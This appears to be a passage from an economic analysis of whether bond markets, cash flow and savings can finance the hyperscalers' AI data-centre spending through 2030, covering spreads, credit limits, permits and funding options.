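The safe rate has also risen. Microsoft's ten-year bonds pay 5.55%, of which 4.9 points are the yield on government debt. AI borrowing may be part of the reason. 卜 cites an estimate by JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest that long-dated borrowing by the five hyperscalers and Nvidia equalled 68% of the US Treasury's new long-dated borrowing in 2026. A few private borrowers are now large enough to compete with the government for funds, whereas in eighteenth-century London the government drew money away from private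 borrowers. But the Federal Reserve was raising rates at the same time, so high yields are not clear evidence that AI has used up the available savings.

If savings were running out, ordinary companies would also have to pay wider spreads, and they don't. 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！* (2026) reports that the average investment-grade spread widened by only 0.01 points between mid-August and mid-October, although interest rates were volatile. Papai warned that this stability depended on a pause in AI bond sales. The pause ended within weeks, when Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle together sold more than $40 billion of bonds. Brill still put the average spread in the high 70s, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), at the end of November.

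Bond buyers mainly object to holding too much debt from the same few companies. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) found that portfolio managers weren't worried about hyperscalers defaulting but were wary of how much more these companies would borrow. 国际财闻汇's *科技巨头们发债如喝水，债市说喝不动了* (2026) cites a portfolio manager at the investment firm Capital Group, who said that many pension funds and insurers put no more than 2% or 3% of their assets into any one borrower's debt. An investor at that limit won't lend more even at a somewhat higher rate. This is credit rationing, as at Hoare's Bank, but caused by the lenders' own rules instead of a usury law. It has been mild so far. To complete a bond sale in August, Alphabet had to offer 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more than its existing bonds paid.

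### Negative cash flow, falling shares and rising plans

Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion of cash in the year to September, up 29% from the year before, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Its spending on property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, rose 82% to $210.7 billion. Free cash flow therefore fell to minus $42.4 billion, from $14.8 billion a year earlier. 姚 and 丁 put Alphabet's free cash flow at minus $9.07 billion for the third quarter alone, and Meta's also turned negative.

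Negative free cash flow is better read as a sign that a company is exposed to the bond market than as a sign that it has run short of money, because a company that had run short would have had to stop spending. If the bond market closed now, Amazon would have to draw down its cash or cut its plans, whereas a year earlier it could have carried on as planned.

Shareholders are uneasy about the spending. Alphabet's shares fell 13% the day after its results, and Meta's fell by the same amount over several days after it raised the lower end of its spending forecast. Amazon's fell 7% in after-hours trading (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft spent less than analysts expected and kept its free cash flow positive, at $18.6 billion, and its share price held fairly steady. Spending was not the only reason for the falls, since Alphabet's profits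 and Amazon's sales had also disappointed investors.

Alphabet said it would spend more than $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion in 2026, and Amazon promised a significant increase on its $220 billion. If finance were limiting these companies, they should have cut their plans instead. Microsoft did cut its forecast for the financial year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, but because some contracts for computing capacity had been delayed. Raised plans are still imperfect evidence, since managers might have raised them further if shareholders had welcomed the increases.

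Smaller companies show clearer signs of a funding shortage. OpenAI had already lowered its target for a funding round. Shares in CoreWeave and its rival Nebius lost at least half their value in the month after October 6, so selling new shares became much more expensive just as lenders were demanding more. According to the Straits Times, higher interest rates have already limited such firms' ability to raise funds.

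Large projects abandoned purely for lack of money are harder to find. One lender's refusal limits construction only if nobody else steps in. In December 2025 Blue Owl decided not to back a $10 billion Oracle data centre in Michigan, but Oracle said its developer had chosen another investor.

### Brill's argument about credit

Matt Brill, who runs investment-grade bond funds at the asset manager Invesco, argues that the pace of AI investment depends partly on whether bond investors will keep buying so much new debt. He expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, which would make the next two years the most dangerous.

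Brill also reports that lenders now want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, and that they prefer finished data centres to construction sites. That preference could slow building even if interest rates stayed the same. Amazon can pay for construction itself and borrow once a site is running, but a small developer with no other money cannot start.

Brill has a financial interest in AI debt, though it is hard to say which way this would bias him. His funds may own hyperscalers' bonds, in which case he benefits when investors trust AI debt. But he also says the funds are holding cash back to buy more as prices fall, so he would benefit if investors demanded higher yields.

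His figures support only the modest version of his claim. The hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly profit before interest, tax and depreciation has grown by $323 billion. Few lenders would worry about a borrower whose additional profit could repay its new debt in little more than a year. But that measure of profit leaves out the falling value of chips, one of the largest costs of running an AI data centre.

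Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds on October 29, according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans*, so Brill was wrong to write on November 30 that it was the only major hyperscaler that had not issued debt in 2026. 姚 and 丁 count the same sale among early November's. Brill's figures for the other four companies add up to $158 billion in dollar bonds. Adding Microsoft's $25 billion gives $183 billion, close to Atkins's total of $182 billion for all five. Investors ordered more than four times as many bonds as Microsoft was selling, according to Söderlund (2026), in *Storslam för Microsoft*. Investors often order more than they expect to receive, but Microsoft plainly had no trouble borrowing.

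The bond market can probably also supply what the companies want in 2027. 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that the five will sell about $400 billion of investment-grade bonds worldwide. If 70% of them are in dollars, as Papai assumes, the dollar bonds would total $280 billion. 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高* (2026) reports that Goldman expects American investment-grade debt to grow by $1.15 trillion in 2027 after repayments. The hyperscalers have little old debt to repay, so they would account for about a quarter of that growth. Goldman still expects spreads to widen only slightly.

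### Chips, electricity and permits

Physical limits seem to constrain the strongest companies more than money does. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers take new computing capacity almost as fast as Amazon installs it, even though the company was installing an AI chip every 14 seconds. When a company has customers waiting and can borrow at 6%, something other than demand or financing is probably delaying construction. The slipped contracts at Microsoft and the long waits for turbines and grid connections that Bryant describes are consistent with this.

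More funding would not help a project that lacks permission to build, and permits became a greater worry in November. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, investors feared that state and local governments would block more data centres, and on November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk.

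However, delays in getting permits or power also raise financing costs. The building and power equipment for a gigawatt site cost about $14 billion. If a hyperscaler has borrowed that much at 6%, waiting a year for a permit or power line costs it $840 million in interest. A company paying 17%, roughly the rate implied by the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default, would owe about $2.4 billion. That price reached its record on the day of the November sell-off, even though the news was about politics and CoreWeave's existing debts had not changed. A physical delay that is a minor problem for Amazon can leave a weak developer unable to raise money.

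Finance could also be slowing the build-out in ways nobody can observe yet. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so developers financed most of those opening in late 2026 when lenders were more generous. In the Railway Mania, construction spending peaked two years after share prices did. If the stricter lending terms of autumn 2026 are preventing projects from starting, the gap in new capacity should appear around 2028, when it will be hard to distinguish from the effect of permits.

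Finance therefore does not seem to be the binding constraint on AI investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet or Meta, which do most of the spending. It has become a serious cost for Oracle, and it probably limits how much CoreWeave and its rivals can invest.

### Spending to 2030 on two growth paths

This could change quickly if spending keeps growing at its recent pace. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew by an average of 49% a year from 2022 to 2026, and by about 85% in 2026. If it starts at $755 billion in 2026, it would reach $3.8 trillion in 2030 by growing 50% a year, or $12.1 trillion by doubling every year.

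Four sources of money could pay for this, each larger than the last or close to it. The estimates of their size in 2030 are rough:

- **The builders' own cash flow.** Brill's forecast of minus $200 billion for free cash flow in 2027, combined with Wachter and Wachter's $1.09 trillion of capital expenditure, implies operating cash flow of about $890 billion. Brill expects profits before depreciation to grow by 30% a year until 2029. If cash flow does the same until 2030, it reaches $2.0 trillion.
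- **New American investment-grade bonds.** Goldman's $1.15 trillion for 2027, after repayments, becomes $1.5 trillion if it grows by 10% a year.
- **American saving.** Households, companies and governments in the United States together save roughly 17% of GDP before depreciation. If GDP grows by 5% a year including inflation, that is $6.5 trillion.
- **World saving.** Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, cites an International Monetary Fund forecast that implies world investment of $37 trillion in 2029. Growth of 5% takes it to about $39 trillion.

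The table compares the bond market only with the spending that builders cannot pay for from their cash flow, while it compares each of the other sources with total spending.

| Source of money | Share needed in 2030 if spending grows 50% a year | Share needed if it doubles | Year it becomes too small (50% / doubling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders' cash flow | 195% | 620% | 2026 / 2026 |
| New American bonds | 120% | 660% | 2030 / 2028 |
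| American saving | 59% | 186% | 2032 / 2030 |
| World saving | 10% | 31% | 2037 / 2032 |

Cash flow is the first limit on spending, and by this estimate the five companies have already reached it. Investors' limits on lending to a single company would probably come next, before the bond market as a whole was exhausted. If every investor kept each company below 3% of its holdings, the five together could make up at most 15% of the market, or $1.2 trillion of an American market of about $8 trillion. If they already owe about $400 billion of that, they could borrow another $800 billion. With spending growing by 50% a year, the shortfalls of 2027 and 2028 add up to almost exactly that amount. Bonds in other currencies and growth in the market itself might postpone the problem by a year or so.

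AI investment could not realistically use all the national saving shown in the table, because other borrowers also need it. The United States already invests more than it saves and covers the difference with foreign money, and most of its saving goes on replacing worn-out capital. Using 59% of national saving for data centres would mean building far fewer houses and factories, or borrowing much more from abroad. But the hyperscalers build all over the world and can draw on foreign savers directly.

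The world would save enough to finance either path until the 2030s. Even if spending doubled every year, it would take only about 8% of world output in 2030, a third of what the planner in Epoch AI's GATE model invests in AI in its first year. The more immediate risk is that lenders' rules, or their doubts about a few companies, will keep savings from reaching the builders.

Martens reached a gloomier conclusion by extrapolating the cost of training the largest AI models, which had grown about 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. Martens assumed that the computing infrastructure costs about ten times as much as a training run and that at least five firms would each build their own. Total investment would then reach $2.5 trillion in 2030 and an impossible $250 trillion, or 160% of world GDP, in 2035. Martens gives the 2030 figure as 7% of world GDP, but it is 7% of world investment and less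 than 2% of world GDP.

That first figure no longer looks far-fetched, since spending would reach it by growing 35% a year from its 2026 level. The 2035 figure mostly shows that no cost can grow 2.5-fold a year for long, but not when or why the growth will stop.

Martens also estimated what would make such spending worthwhile. Suppose $1 trillion of AI investment raises productivity by 3% in nine-tenths of the economy, so that output rises by 2.7%. If AI companies capture half of that gain, they recover their $1 trillion only in an economy of about $74 trillion, roughly the size of all the advanced economies combined. Martens therefore called $1 trillion a credible choke-point. But this calculation requires the investment to pay for itself in a single year, whereas productivity gains usually last. If investors need $400 billion a year, enough for a 15% return and 25% depreciation, an economy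 of about $30 trillion would be large enough, and the US economy alone is that size.

### Ways to widen the pool of funds

Revenue from AI customers would help most, because it provides cash and reassures lenders. Amazon's cloud business has annualized revenue of $184 billion, and Jassy expects it to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That revenue would reach $1 trillion in about five years if it grew 40% a year.

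Even that is small compared with the sums in the projection. If spending grows by 50% a year, the builders will be $1.9 trillion short in 2030. If 60 cents of each extra dollar of revenue remain after running costs, customers would have to pay them about $3.1 trillion more a year than Brill's profit forecast already assumes to close that gap. That is 6% of the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world now pays its workers. If spending doubles every year, customers would have to pay $17 trillion more, or about a third of the world's wages. Revenue can therefore finance the faster path only if AI is already doing a large part of the world's work by 2030.

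Companies could also sell new shares. The Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4% on November 5, erasing $2.5 trillion, so its members were still worth about $37 trillion. New shares worth 5% of that would raise $1.8 trillion, nearly enough to cover the 2030 shortfall on the slower path. But Papai expects the hyperscalers to raise less from shares in 2027, and another fall in share prices could quickly reduce how much companies can raise this way. In Caballero's model, a rise of less than one percentage point in the return that investors require can end the boom.

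A government could lend to builders or guarantee their debts. The US government pays about 4.9% on ten-year debt, so its guarantee would be worth a great deal to a company facing a rate of 17%, but very little to Microsoft. A guarantee also makes taxpayers bear the losses and gives lenders much less reason to check whether a project is any good. If the government borrowed the whole $1.9 trillion, its 2030 deficit would increase by about 5% of GDP, and the deficit is already around 6%. The government would mostly be competing with private borrowers for the same savings. To increase total saving, it would have to tax or ration consumption, as it did in the Second World War.

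Insurers could lend more if they or their regulators relaxed the limits on lending to a single borrower. Raising the limit from 3% to 5% across an $8 trillion market would let the five companies borrow another $800 billion between them. But that increase would happen only once, and the shortfall recurs every year. In 2030, the extra borrowing would cover about five months of the shortfall on the slower path.

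Banks face a similar limit. A bank that must hold $10 of its own capital against every $100 of loans can lend $1 trillion on $100 billion of capital. If regulators cut the requirement to $8, the same capital supports $1.25 trillion. The extra $250 billion would help developers that cannot sell bonds. But the bank would then fail after losing 8% of its loans instead of 10%, and loans to AI companies are likely to go bad together.
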